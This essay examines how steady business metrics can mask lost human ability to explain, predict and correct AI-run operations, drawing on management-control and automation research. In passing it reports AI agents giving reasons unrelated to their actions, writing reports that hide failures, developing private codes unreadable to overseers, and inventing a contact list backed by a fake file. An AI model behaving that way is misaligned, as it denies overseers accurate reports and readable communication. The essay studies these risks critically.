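# Why good performance metrics can hide loss of understanding in AI-run operations

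## Good results and the ability to explain them

Businesses judge their operations by metrics such as revenue, customer cases resolved or software changes shipped. When AI systems do the work, these metrics can hold steady or improve while the people in charge lose the ability to explain or correct the results. The loss is easy to miss because people have little reason to ask how the work gets done when the metrics are on target.

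An AI-run operation is a business process in which AI agents make most of the routine decisions, while people set the goals and review the results. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying stock or changing code, whereas a simple chatbot returns one answer to one question. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), similarly defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Developers do not write out these steps beforehand, but build agents to cope with varied situations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that, for this reason, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent may take or every way it may fail.

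A supervisor who wonders why refunds went up can ask the clerks who handled them, but AI agents produce their intermediate steps faster than anyone can usefully read them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at chosen points instead, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. It also recommends that developers relax the approval requirements for agents with a good record. That is sensible as far as the agent is concerned, but the record measures the agent's performance, and it can be excellent while the people who no longer approve the work forget how to do it.

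Even where people still approve an AI's work, approval can become a habit. Xiankun Wu, whose company Kuse sells AI "employees", told a conference in December 2026 that he had handed many tasks to agents, grown tired of reviewing their work, and ended up just pressing OK. "I thought I was in control," he said, according to a *Fortune* article of that title (Ganglani, 2026).

### Three tests of understanding

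Understanding here means that the people responsible can explain why a result occurred, predict what a change would do, and correct a fault. Each ability can be tested separately. To test explanation, someone asks why last month's figure moved and compares the answer with the records. To test prediction, the manager writes down the expected effect of a change before anyone makes it. To test correction, a team has to find and repair a real or planted fault, without the agent if necessary.

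An imaginary furniture retailer uses an AI agent to answer customer enquiries, move delivery dates and issue refunds. The target is for the agent to resolve 80% of cases without passing them to a person, and for six months it has resolved between 82% and 85%. In this example, the figures are accurate and the customers whose cases were resolved got what they needed, so the manager is right that results are good.

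Someone asks her why the rate rose in the spring. She cannot say whether the agent's answers improved, whether the shop sold fewer self-assembly wardrobes and so got fewer difficult complaints, or whether the agent began to grant refunds where it used to offer repairs. The company also plans to cut the return period from sixty days to thirty, and she cannot say whether the resolution rate will drop by one point or by twenty, because she does not know how many of the resolved cases are late returns. Some weeks later the agent starts to promise delivery dates that the warehouse cannot meet. The fault may lie in its instructions, its link to the stock records or a new version of the underlying model. She does not know which, and the staff who once scheduled deliveries by hand have left. She fails all three tests, and nothing in her monthly report showed this until the delivery promises went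 wrong.

Someone can have some of the three abilities without the others. A manager may fix a fault by going back to last week's settings and never learn the cause. Someone who has watched an operation for years may predict it fairly well by rule of thumb without being able to explain it. Evidence about one ability therefore does not show whether someone has the others, so it matters which one a study measured.

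The words "without the agent" matter because an agent can supply a fluent explanation that the manager then repeats, and that explanation may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the people responsible for AI-produced research by having them explain the work without AI assistance. No one person has to understand everything, as long as some responsible human understands each key aspect. The paper is about AI research, but it seems fair to infer that the director of a furniture shop need not know how the agent reads the stock records if somebody else in the company does.

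There is a reasonable case for relying on good results alone as long as conditions stay the same. Most people drive cars they could not repair, and executives have always relied on specialists whose work they could not do. The case weakens when prices, customers or rules change, because past results are then a less reliable guide to the future, and it weakens further when something breaks. Those specialists also understood the work, whereas in an AI-run operation there may be nobody in the company who does.

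*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control depends, among other things, on a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A metric belongs to sensing, and even there it can fail by being too coarse or arriving too late. The retailer's manager had an adequate metric but lacked the knowledge to decide and intervene. The paper adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. That fits this case, since the agent did not resist or deceive her and was not trying to take over the delivery schedule.

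### False metrics and opaque models

Two other problems are easily confused with this one. One is that a metric can stop measuring what it should. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law goes back to a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The furniture retailer would have this problem if its agent marked cases as resolved whenever a customer gave up and stopped writing.

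A manager might know about that trick and understand her operation thoroughly, including why the figure is false. In the example above, the figure was true but the manager understood very little. The remedies also differ. A better definition of "resolved" would fix a false metric, but it would not teach anyone how the agent sets delivery dates. The two problems are still connected, because a person who cannot explain a figure will have trouble noticing when it becomes inaccurate.

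The other problem is that the models themselves are opaque. Agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a vast array of numbers adjusted during training and not from rules that a programmer wrote, and researchers can explain only parts of how these networks arrive at an output. Understanding an operation does not require understanding its neural network, a standard nobody could meet. Bodkin and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, even for people who build AI systems. Their audits would require deep understanding of a contribution's design, of how the implementation behaves and of the process that produced it, and good familiarity with its findings. They expect no more knowledge of models' internal workings than the industry in general has.

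Managers of human staff work on similar terms. A sales director can explain why the northern region sold more this year without knowing what happens in the salespeople's brains. To explain an agent's results in the same way, a manager needs to know what information it receives, what it is allowed to do, which kinds of case it handles badly, and what happens to those cases afterwards. Sometimes the cause of an error lies inside the model and the manager can't explain it further, but can still know how often the error occurs, under what conditions, and which check catches it.

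### How much companies delegate

AI laboratories have handed agents a large share of their own work. Ordinary companies have delegated less, though estimates of how much vary considerably with the survey question.

Official statistics cover the most firms but are the least specific about how those firms use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the Bureau's results up to early October 2026 and found that about 41% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, as did between 21% and 34% in the smaller size classes. These figures include any use of AI, so a firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a firm whose AI agents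 reorder the stock.

In a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues in May and June 2026, 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports lower shares for individual functions, with 12% of all respondents scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. A company that is scaling agents may well be doing so in only one or two functions.

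Surveys seem to contradict one another on what these agents may do on their own. The consulting firm EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41% said that their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had the means to monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. EY's own release adds that 99% of the organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required intervention. EY advises companies on such controls, so its account of the gap between what agents may do and how well organisations can control them should be treated with some care. However, another survey points in the same direction. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*,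 Pogorelec (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said that their AI can act on its own.

By contrast, PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), from July, found that all the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms it surveyed confined their agents to looking things up. Heavier users also show signs of caution. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of them either let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Because the question combines permission with plans, some of that fall may reflect postponed plans rather than withdrawn permissions.

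Much of the contradiction probably comes from differences in the questions. A company can truthfully report that an agent makes material decisions if this happens in one process out of fifty, while a survey of wholesalers and builders includes industries where agents mostly retrieve information. Most likely, many large organisations have given some agents real authority somewhere, but few run most of their operations this way. Delegation also spreads through individual employees. The networking equipment maker Cisco has given each of its 90,000 employees a personal agent since August 2026, and Ganglani quotes one of its managing directors as saying that a human must always stand behind the agent and be accountable for it. A company can assign that accountability by decree, but ensuring that the person understands what the agent does takes more work.

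### Why the evidence comes in different kinds

A direct test would follow the same operation for a year or two and record both its metrics and how well the people responsible can explain, predict and correct it. Companies routinely collect metrics but seldom measure understanding. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their automated research and found none on whether staff understand it. Showing that understanding has been *lost* also requires a baseline, because some managers had only a hazy idea of how their departments worked even when people did everything. Researchers have therefore studied the question in several different ways.

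Experiments are the best guide to causes. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and test them afterwards, a difference in scores comes from the AI, not from the kind of person who likes to use it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, did this with software developers learning a new programming library, and found that AI use impaired their grasp of the concepts. But such control requires a small task and a short time, so this sort of experiment cannot show what happens to a service department after two years.

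Surveys reach thousands of organisations and can show how common a practice is, or how common people say it is. Their results depend on wording. When the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, the share of large firms answering yes went from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, and Willison rightly warns against comparing the two figures. A more serious problem with using surveys to measure understanding is that people who have lost track of an operation may not know it. Wu says that for some time he would have answered that he was in charge.

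Studies of organisations use the records that work leaves behind. Bodkin and colleagues, for instance, examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Such data come from real work by people who were not performing for a researcher. But review comments indicate attention, which is only a proxy for understanding, and many things besides AI may have changed in the same months.

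Case reports can follow a single company from the decision to delegate to the moment somebody could not explain a result. They prove that a company can lose understanding this way, and often suggest how. We can't use them to estimate how often it happens, because journalists write about the striking failures and founders tell their better stories at conferences.

An older body of work on how managers use figures distinguishes diagnostic control, in which managers watch a metric for exceptions, from interactive control, in which they regularly debate it with subordinates. It is the most developed theory available for this problem. But the subordinates in this work are nearly always people, who can be asked what they think and may volunteer bad news, so any application of the theory to AI agents is an inference.

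## Theory: two ways for managers to use the same figures

In the 1980s Robert Simons of Harvard Business School found that large companies had much the same budgets, sales reports and project plans, but their top managers used them very differently. Some only watched for missed targets, which he called diagnostic control. Others argued over the figures with subordinates all year, which he called interactive control.

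### Diagnostic control

In *Strategy Execution Module 11*, a text for business students, Simons (2016) writes that managers can use a system diagnostically only if they can set a goal in advance, measure the output, calculate the difference, and use that difference to bring performance back into line. He compares this to a car's cruise control, which holds the speed and leaves the driver free to think about the next turn. Managers set the main goals perhaps once a year, and staff accountants send them periodic reports of exceptions. Under this approach, called management by exception, managers investigate if a report shows a significant departure from plan and otherwise turn to something else.

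The manager of the imaginary furniture retailer was following the textbook. Her agent beat its target for six months, so she had no exception to investigate.

A manager may learn little even from an exception. Simons points out that subordinates watch the same figures as their boss and have often begun to fix a problem by the time she hears of it, so she needs only a brief conversation to confirm the repair. With human staff this is efficient, and the people who made the repair know what went wrong. If an AI agent detects that its delivery bookings are failing and works around the fault, the boss gets the same reassurance, but perhaps no employee knows the cause.

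Simons thinks the top managers of a large company could neither communicate a strategy nor carry it out without diagnostic control systems, because the company could report thousands of measures to them and they can't study them all. In *Levers of Control* (1994), he traces both the power and the risk of these systems to how little attention managers give them. His examples mostly concern people who distort the figures. At the retailer Nordstrom, which tracked sales per hour, some employees claimed that supervisors had pressed them to under-report their hours. Simons says much less about how inattentive managers can lose track of an operation even when nobody distorts its figures.

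### Interactive control

Simons (1991), in *Strategic Orientation and Top Management Attention to Control Systems*, calls a system interactive when top managers use it to involve themselves personally and regularly in their subordinates' decisions. He gives four conditions that are typically present:

1. The information is an important and recurring item on the agenda of the highest levels of management.
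2. Operating managers at every level have to give the process frequent, regular attention.
3. Superiors, subordinates and peers meet face to face to interpret and discuss the data.
4. Participants continually challenge the data, the assumptions behind it and the plans for action.

The health-care company Johnson & Johnson used its profit plan in this way. Operating managers revised and re-estimated the plan throughout the year, in a process Simons describes as intense and continuous. In most of the other businesses he studied, top managers approved an annual budget and then left it alone, while staff groups compared results with it and reported the exceptions. The plans themselves could have looked identical in both kinds of company. Simons insists in his teaching text that the difference between diagnostic and interactive control lies entirely in how managers use a system, not in its technical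 design.

*Control in an Age of Empowerment* (Simons, 1995) reports that Johnson & Johnson's managers kept asking what had changed since the last forecast, why, and what they were going to do about it. Answering those questions exercises all three parts of understanding, because managers have to explain a result, make a new prediction and propose a correction. At the next round, they find out whether the prediction was accurate. A manager who only checks whether profit is within 5% of budget does none of this while profit stays within that range.

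He also describes PepsiCo, where 60 or 70 people began working on new market-share figures when they arrived each week, because they expected senior managers to ask questions. At the newspaper *USA Today*, another of his examples, senior managers met key subordinates every week to go through a packet of reports on advertising sales. They looked for unexpected successes as well as shortfalls, and the meetings led to new products, such as colour advertisements that filled only part of a page.

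### Thirty health-care businesses

The 1991 paper is based on interviews. Johnson & Johnson's managers gave Simons a list of nineteen significant competitors. Sixteen companies took part and provided data on thirty separate businesses. He conducted about five interviews per company, averaging two hours each, with top managers and their direct reports. He also read analysts' reports, press articles and internal documents, and sat in on some meetings.

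Simons classed a system as interactive if the top manager said that using it personally, regularly and often was a top priority for himself and his subordinates, and that it set the agenda for regular meetings where they reviewed data and plans. He classed it as diagnostic if the top manager had little to do with it, delegated its operation, and relied on others to tell him when it needed his attention. Subordinates confirmed these accounts independently. Simons regarded the two classes as the ends of a continuum, but found most cases easy to sort. Managers who used a system interactively had its reports close at hand and kept bringing them out during the interview.

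In seventeen of the thirty businesses, top managers had a clear idea of where the business was going, and all seventeen used exactly one system interactively. The table shows which systems managers chose in the whole sample.

| Businesses | What top managers debated | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Progress of selected projects | New technology that could undermine low-cost products |
| 5 | Profit plans | Keeping a lead in innovative, high-priced products |
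| 6 | Sales of each brand | Finding new life in mature products |
| 3 | Political, social and technical news | Changes in regulation and public opinion |
| 2 | Staff development and succession | How to evolve while growing into new markets |
| 6 | Every system | How to change during a crisis, after a merger or under a new leader |
| 5 | No system | No shared concern |

Simons uses the idea of strategic uncertainty to explain why companies that competed on low cost did not spend their meetings on cost accounting. A strategic uncertainty is a change or unknown that could undermine the way a business expects to succeed, such as a new technology or a shift in customers' tastes. One maker of tubing and syringes needed efficient factories, but its managers worried more that a technical breakthrough would make their products obsolete. They met for several days each month to argue about a dozen or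 so emerging technologies.

According to Simons, these companies could safely leave costs to exception reports because people throughout the organisation already understood what kept costs low. On this account, diagnostic control is sensible for work that the company knows how to do, and it relies on knowledge that staff gained by doing that work. An AI-run operation may not have that knowledge. The retailer's directors might consider customer service routine and leave it to exception reports, as the syringe maker did with costs, even though the people who understood the routine have left.

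In six businesses, top managers debated the figures from every system at once. Three of these businesses had suffered losses from failed strategies, two successful ones had new leaders, and one had just completed a merger. The practice lasted eight to twelve months. Simons reports "incredible stress" as top managers asked about information that many subordinates did not fully understand, and he warns of overload and superficial analysis. Once the crisis eased, the top managers picked one system to debate and went back to exception reports for the others. Top managers have limited attention, and if they divide it among all the figures, their subordinates can't tell which questions matter most.

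One of the businesses in crisis had hired a new top manager, who made every system interactive. Simons notes that this helped the manager learn the critical aspects of the business and judge the people in it. This is the study's closest example of a leader learning to understand an unfamiliar operation, and the manager did it by questioning the people who ran it.

Simons studied large, profitable companies in one American industry, and some of his groups contain only two or three businesses. He did not test whether debating a set of figures helped managers explain their operations or improved their companies' results. His evidence shows that both practices existed and suggests why managers chose one or the other. Other researchers have since used surveys and experiments to test the effects of interactive control.

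### Beliefs and boundaries

Diagnostic and interactive control are two of Simons's four "levers of control". The other two are beliefs systems and boundary systems. Beliefs systems are statements of values and purpose, such as Johnson & Johnson's credo. Managers use them to inspire staff and guide them where no rule applies. Boundary systems are rules about what staff must not do, such as a construction company's ban on its managers working in countries where business requires bribes.

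The levers are supposed to support one another. Boundaries seem the easiest to apply to AI agents, since a company can deny an agent access to the payroll or cap the size of each refund it grants. Such a boundary can prevent an expensive mistake, but it does not show why the agent granted the refunds below the cap.

### Monitoring agents by exception

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, published a guide called "Steps of AI Adoption" in July 2026. Bodkin and colleagues summarise its later steps. At step 3, agents develop software and people manage by exception, using automatic reviews and controls on the agents' inputs as safeguards. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents are running, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3, moving towards step 4.

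This describes diagnostic control in almost the same words that Simons used. Steering by intent roughly means setting goals, and monitoring by exception means waiting for a report that something has gone wrong. Bodkin and colleagues observe that none of these steps includes a check on whether people understand the work. Cherny's guide gives the recommendations of a leading developer of agents and is not evidence of how most companies work.

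The software engineer Addy Osmani describes a similar arrangement in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026). In his most advanced setup, a "manager agent" delegates work to other agents, keeps checking their output and brings people only the decisions that a human must make. Osmani also calls this "management by exception". He does not recommend it for everything, and says that engineers normally move between levels of autonomy during a day. For each task, he wants them to ask what checking would justify the level they choose.

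In Simons's scheme, staff accountants compile the exception reports, and a sceptical boss can ask them what they left out. If a manager agent decides what counts as an exception, the people above it depend on its criteria for what is normal. Management researchers raised a similar concern before AI agents existed. *Interactive Control Systems*, a chapter of *Levers of Control*, cites Hedberg and Jönsson's 1978 argument that control systems filter and homogenise information until the signs of disruptive change disappear. Simons agrees that diagnostic systems constrain the search for new opportunities, and proposes interactive control to counteract this.

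### The four conditions when the subordinate is an agent

Simons studied how new strategies form among people, so applying his four conditions to AI agents extends them beyond his research. Researchers who now study management control and AI often focus on how AI helps to control people, rather than on how people should control an AI subordinate. For example, *Management Control in the Age of AI*, from the University of Duisburg-Essen's research group on the subject, lists questions such as how employees perceive AI-driven controls and whether AI can take over some kinds of control without eroding accountability.

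The condition that top managers keep the figures on their agenda is the easiest to meet. Nothing about the agent would prevent the retailer's directors from discussing the resolution rate every month, even when it is on target. They may not want to, since companies delegate work partly to save managers' time and an on-target figure is dull to discuss. They would need to see a strategic uncertainty behind the figure to keep discussing it. Simons's examples of such uncertainties, like competition and regulation, mostly lie outside the company. But a business that depends on one agent for all its customer service could reasonably add the agent to the list, because a new version of the underlying model might change how the agent treats every customer at once.

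Regular attention from operating managers at every level is much harder to preserve, because the levels may no longer exist. An agent could do the weekly work of PepsiCo's 60 or 70 people in minutes, and perhaps do it better. But those people got to know the market by preparing for difficult questions, and they lose that practice if the agent prepares the answers. The retailer could keep some of that practice by having a few warehouse and customer service employees read a sample of the agent's cases each week and account for any change in the figures. This would use up part of what the company saved by automating.

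Face-to-face discussion works because the participants know different things. A warehouse supervisor knows which lorries break down, and a salesperson knows which customers are about to leave. An agent is a better source than either in one respect, because it can have a record of every conversation it has held and can answer questions at any hour. But its explanation of an action may not reflect what caused it, as in the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Human subordinates also mislead their bosses. In Simons's study of ten newly appointed chief executives, several division managers under pressure from demanding targets made false accounting entries, and one retail company lost heavily because it based stock decisions on the falsified data.

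A meeting of people therefore does not guarantee honesty, but the participants have separate sources of knowledge and can contradict one another. Copies of one agent working from the same records are less likely to do so. An independent source, such as the warehouse's own log of what left the building and when, would be a better check on the agent than another copy of it.

The remaining condition is continual challenge to data, assumptions and plans. The retailer could give the agent a batch of last month's refund requests again, with one instruction changed, and compare the decisions. This would not work with a clerk, who would remember the cases or guess the purpose of the exercise. A rerun tests an assumption more directly than arguing about it does, but somebody has to think of the assumption first. The syringe maker's managers could challenge one another about new technologies because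 each already knew something about the business. The retailer's manager does not know how many resolved cases are late returns, so she is unlikely to ask what the agent assumes about them. She could tell the agent to list objections to its own plans, but she would have trouble picking out the one that matters.

Simons saw learning as the purpose of all this effort. Top managers show by their attention which questions they care about, people across the company look for answers, and new plans come out of the debate. When an agent does the work, the company can improve its performance by editing its instructions or switching to a better model. The resolution rate may then rise without any employee learning more about why customers complain. A better result from human subordinates is at least weak evidence that somebody has learned something, but a better result from agents may be no evidence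 that any employee has.

### Can questioning an agent count as interactive control?

Suppose the retailer's manager is alarmed by the last section of her monthly report and starts spending an hour every Monday questioning the agent about the previous week. She asks why the rate changed, which cases were hard for it and what it would do if the return period fell to thirty days. This is more than diagnostic control, because she no longer waits for an exception before asking questions.

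Her use of the figures is still not interactive by the standard of the 1991 study, and falls somewhere in the middle of Simons's continuum. She is personally and regularly involved, but Simons also required a series of meetings in which direct subordinates and others reviewed the data and the resulting plans. Her Monday sessions involve only her and an agent. She may hear a plausible explanation each week and accept it, much as Wu ended up pressing OK.

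She could go further by treating the agent's answers as claims to check. If the agent attributes the spring rise to fewer wardrobe sales, she can look in the sales ledger to see whether wardrobe sales fell. She could write down her own forecast for the shorter return period before asking for the agent's, then take both to the heads of the warehouse and finance departments and let them find fault with the reasoning. People would then argue about the agent's analysis, as they did about the market-share figures at PepsiCo. That seems close enough to what Simons described to be called interactive use, provided the people in the room know enough to disagree with the agent. A comprehension audit could test whether they do.

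## Theory: how results can improve while understanding falls

A manager who watches for exceptions relies on the metric to move when something goes wrong. But in an AI-run operation, the metric can improve while the agent does worse on difficult cases and the staff forget how to handle them.

### What an average leaves out

An imaginary travel insurer decides 20,000 claims a month. About 95% are routine, like a lost suitcase with a receipt, and 5% are unusual, like an illness that began in one country and led to an operation in another. The clerks who used to decide the claims got 96% of the routine ones and 90% of the unusual ones right. An AI agent now gets 99% of the routine claims right but only 50% of the unusual ones.

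| | Claims | Errors with clerks | Errors with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 19,000 | 760 | 190 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |
| All | 20,000 | 860 | 690 |
| Overall accuracy | | 95.7% | about 96.6% |

The overall rate weights each group by its share of the claims. The improvement on routine claims adds 2.85 points (95% of 3) and the decline on unusual claims subtracts 2 points (5% of 40), so the overall rate rises. Accuracy on unusual claims could fall to 33% before the overall rate dropped below its old level.

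The insurer's manager can truthfully report 170 fewer errors a month. But if correcting a wrong decision costs £20 in a routine case and £500 in an unusual one, the monthly cost of errors has risen from about £65,000 to about £254,000.

A random spot check would probably not alert her. Only about ten of 200 claims would be unusual, and the expected number of errors in the whole sample falls from about nine to seven. Checking unusual claims separately would work better, but somebody has to know which claims are unusual. The clerks knew from experience that illnesses involving two countries cause trouble. Once they have left, the company will probably sort claims by whatever categories its database contains, and these may not pick out the difficult ones.

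An average can also hide changes in a real agent's performance. The recruitment firm micro1 uses an agent to conduct job interviews by video. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed 2,611 of these interviews, which human reviewers had scored on nine aspects such as interruptions, pacing and sound quality. After one update, the average score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the share of interviews with a critical failure, such as a dropped session, also rose by 4.7 percentage points. The firm had a record of the rise in failures only because its reviewers flagged critical failures separately.

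### Skills that nobody uses

People who can recognise and handle difficult cases may lose that ability even if they stay. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators, which usually includes taking over when the automatic system fails. Operators must then do the hardest part of the job without the daily work that used to prepare them for it.

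Some of what operators lose is physical skill. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner again, and may not know whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy correction.

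The loss of knowledge matters more for office work. Bainbridge points out that people recall what they use often, and that they build up working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching does not replace this. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no time to do this.

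Watching the system does not keep people in practice, and they do not watch it well for long. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A manager can probably read a monthly report just as inattentively.

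Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. By analogy, if the insurer's agent stops being able to read one hospital's invoices, it may ask each patient for another copy. The claims still go through, a little late, and nobody investigates.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. She also reports a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. If the same is true of AI agents, a company's early results with them are a poor guide to its later results. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the basic skills. Bainbridge did not measure how quickly skills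 fade, but later researchers have measured this loss of skill.

An organisation might let this happen even if its managers see it coming. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. When the checker is better, extra human skill adds less while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak checker keeps all its routine practice. It catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With the strongest checker, the organisation keeps no routine practice and catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails.

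These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. The simulated organisation starts to rebuild its skills at once, and after ten periods the difference has shrunk to 6 points. Most of the damage therefore comes early in a failure, before the organisation has had time to react.

### Recovery time is missing from the monthly figures

The damage from a serious fault depends largely on how long people take to find and repair it. The expected yearly loss is the number of faults per year multiplied by the hours each one lasts and the loss per hour.

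Suppose that a fault at the furniture retailer makes its agent promise ten false delivery dates an hour, and that each costs the shop £50 in refunds and second trips. In the agent's first year, the shop has two such faults. The old schedulers still work there and repair each in six hours, so the loss is 2 × 6 × £500, or £6,000. By the third year, the agent has improved and the shop can expect only one fault a year. But the schedulers have left, and their successors would need three days to trace a fault. The expected loss is now 1 × 72 × £500, or £36,000, which is six times the first-year loss even though the number of faults has halved.

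In a month without a fault, none of this affects the figures. If faults occur at random and average one a year, the shop has a 37% chance of getting through a year without one. The manager would then see a better record than in the agent's first year. Even a company that tracks its repair times learns nothing new about them when there is nothing to repair, unless it plants a fault as an exercise.

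A company also cannot count on training people once the trouble starts. Gan and Gan give a simple calculation in which a team loses 10% of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at the required level until the training takes effect, the team must start with about 37% more skill than it needs. Switching the agent off does not help much either. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that the company may still be short of skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge, and that those who remain may have lost confidence in their own judgement.

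### When agents write for one another

Many operations use several agents that pass work to one another. If people can read the agents' messages, they can sometimes trace a bad result to the step where it began. But ordinary language is an inefficient way for models to exchange information, so developers have a reason to replace it.

*Beyond tokens* (2026) describes latent communication, in which one model sends another its internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, instead of words. This can carry thousands of times more information per step, but people need special tools to interpret it. According to the paper, developers have largely settled on using words for final answers and justifications, and vectors for the signals along the way. A manager could then read the agents' conclusion and their stated reasons for it, but not the exchange that led to it.

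Agents can also drift from ordinary language without anyone planning it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites research in which groups of agents, trained to score well on a task, developed private codes that researchers could not reliably translate. The score depended only on task success, so a more efficient code raised it whether or not people could read the messages. The paper proposes testing agents on shared events and restricting them to terms they use in the same way, which cut disagreements between language models by 51%. But people may still not understand the terms that agents agree on.

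Readable messages do not guarantee understanding either. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an incident in AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

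In that case people could at least identify the original mistake. Reid and colleagues also describe "diffuse causation", in which harm results from many actions that were each reasonable. Even with complete records, a manager will not be able to identify one agent that went wrong.

### The measurability gap

All this makes an agent's work expensive to check, while the work itself keeps getting cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on this contrast. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They start from two shares of all the tasks in an economy:

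- m_A is the share that agents can do for less than a human worker's wage.
- m_H is the share whose results people can check at an affordable cost.

The measurability gap is the first share minus the second:

Δm = m_A − m_H

Catalini and colleagues call both shares "measurability" because they think agents can take over a task once someone can define a metric for success, and they see checking as measurement done afterwards. A made-up economy with 100 tasks shows how the formula works.

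| | Agents cheaper | People cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable to check | 35 | 25 |
| Too expensive to check | 15 | 25 |

Agents are cheaper for 50 of the 100 tasks and people can afford to check 60, so the gap is minus 10 points. Firms can still profitably give agents 15 tasks that nobody can afford to check, even though the negative gap looks like spare capacity for checking. This happens because agents aren't yet cheaper for 25 of the 60 checkable tasks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative, and see the real risk in those 15 tasks. If agents became cheaper for 90 of the 100 tasks, including 55 of the 60 checkable ones, the gap would be 30 points and the unchecked group would grow to 35 tasks.

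In the model, the cost of checking is the wage times the time until the true result is known, divided by the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, a bad investment only after years. People gain experience by doing the work or practising on simulations, and they lose a fixed fraction of it in each period. If agents take over 80% of this practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by 80%, and checking costs five times as much at the same wage. Automation therefore widens the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check, because it increases the first and reduces the second.

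Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will use AI agents for tasks that nobody checks, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the damage. They also expect firms to cut the junior jobs in which future checkers would have learned. As human checking becomes relatively more expensive, firms will use AI to check AI, and the recorded share of checked work will rise. But if the checker misses the same kinds of mistakes as the agent, it will tend to approve the agent's mistakes, and confidence in the work will rise without good reason.

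These theoretical predictions depend on the assumption that people get less practice as agents improve. In the model, simulated practice, quicker feedback and laws that make firms pay for the damage would each narrow the gap. In Gan and Gan's main simulation, however, the organisation pays for all the harm from its errors and still lets its staff's skills decline, so liability alone would not solve the problem.

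### Capability debt

Rohde's *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls the accumulated loss "capability debt". A company takes on this debt when it keeps up its visible output by weakening the skills, review and training that later work depends on. Rohde divides the process into masking and erosion. During masking, managers see plausible AI output and believe they have replaced what their staff could do. Managers who treat a metric as the goal itself, a habit called surrogation, seem especially likely to believe this. Erosion follows when managers act on this belief and hire fewer people, so knowledge leaves the company and no juniors arrive to learn it.

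*Cognitive Debt* (2026) applies a related idea to individuals. It counts anything a person has produced with AI as debt if they could not reproduce, check or correct it alone. People reduce this debt through deliberate practice, such as working through a problem by hand.

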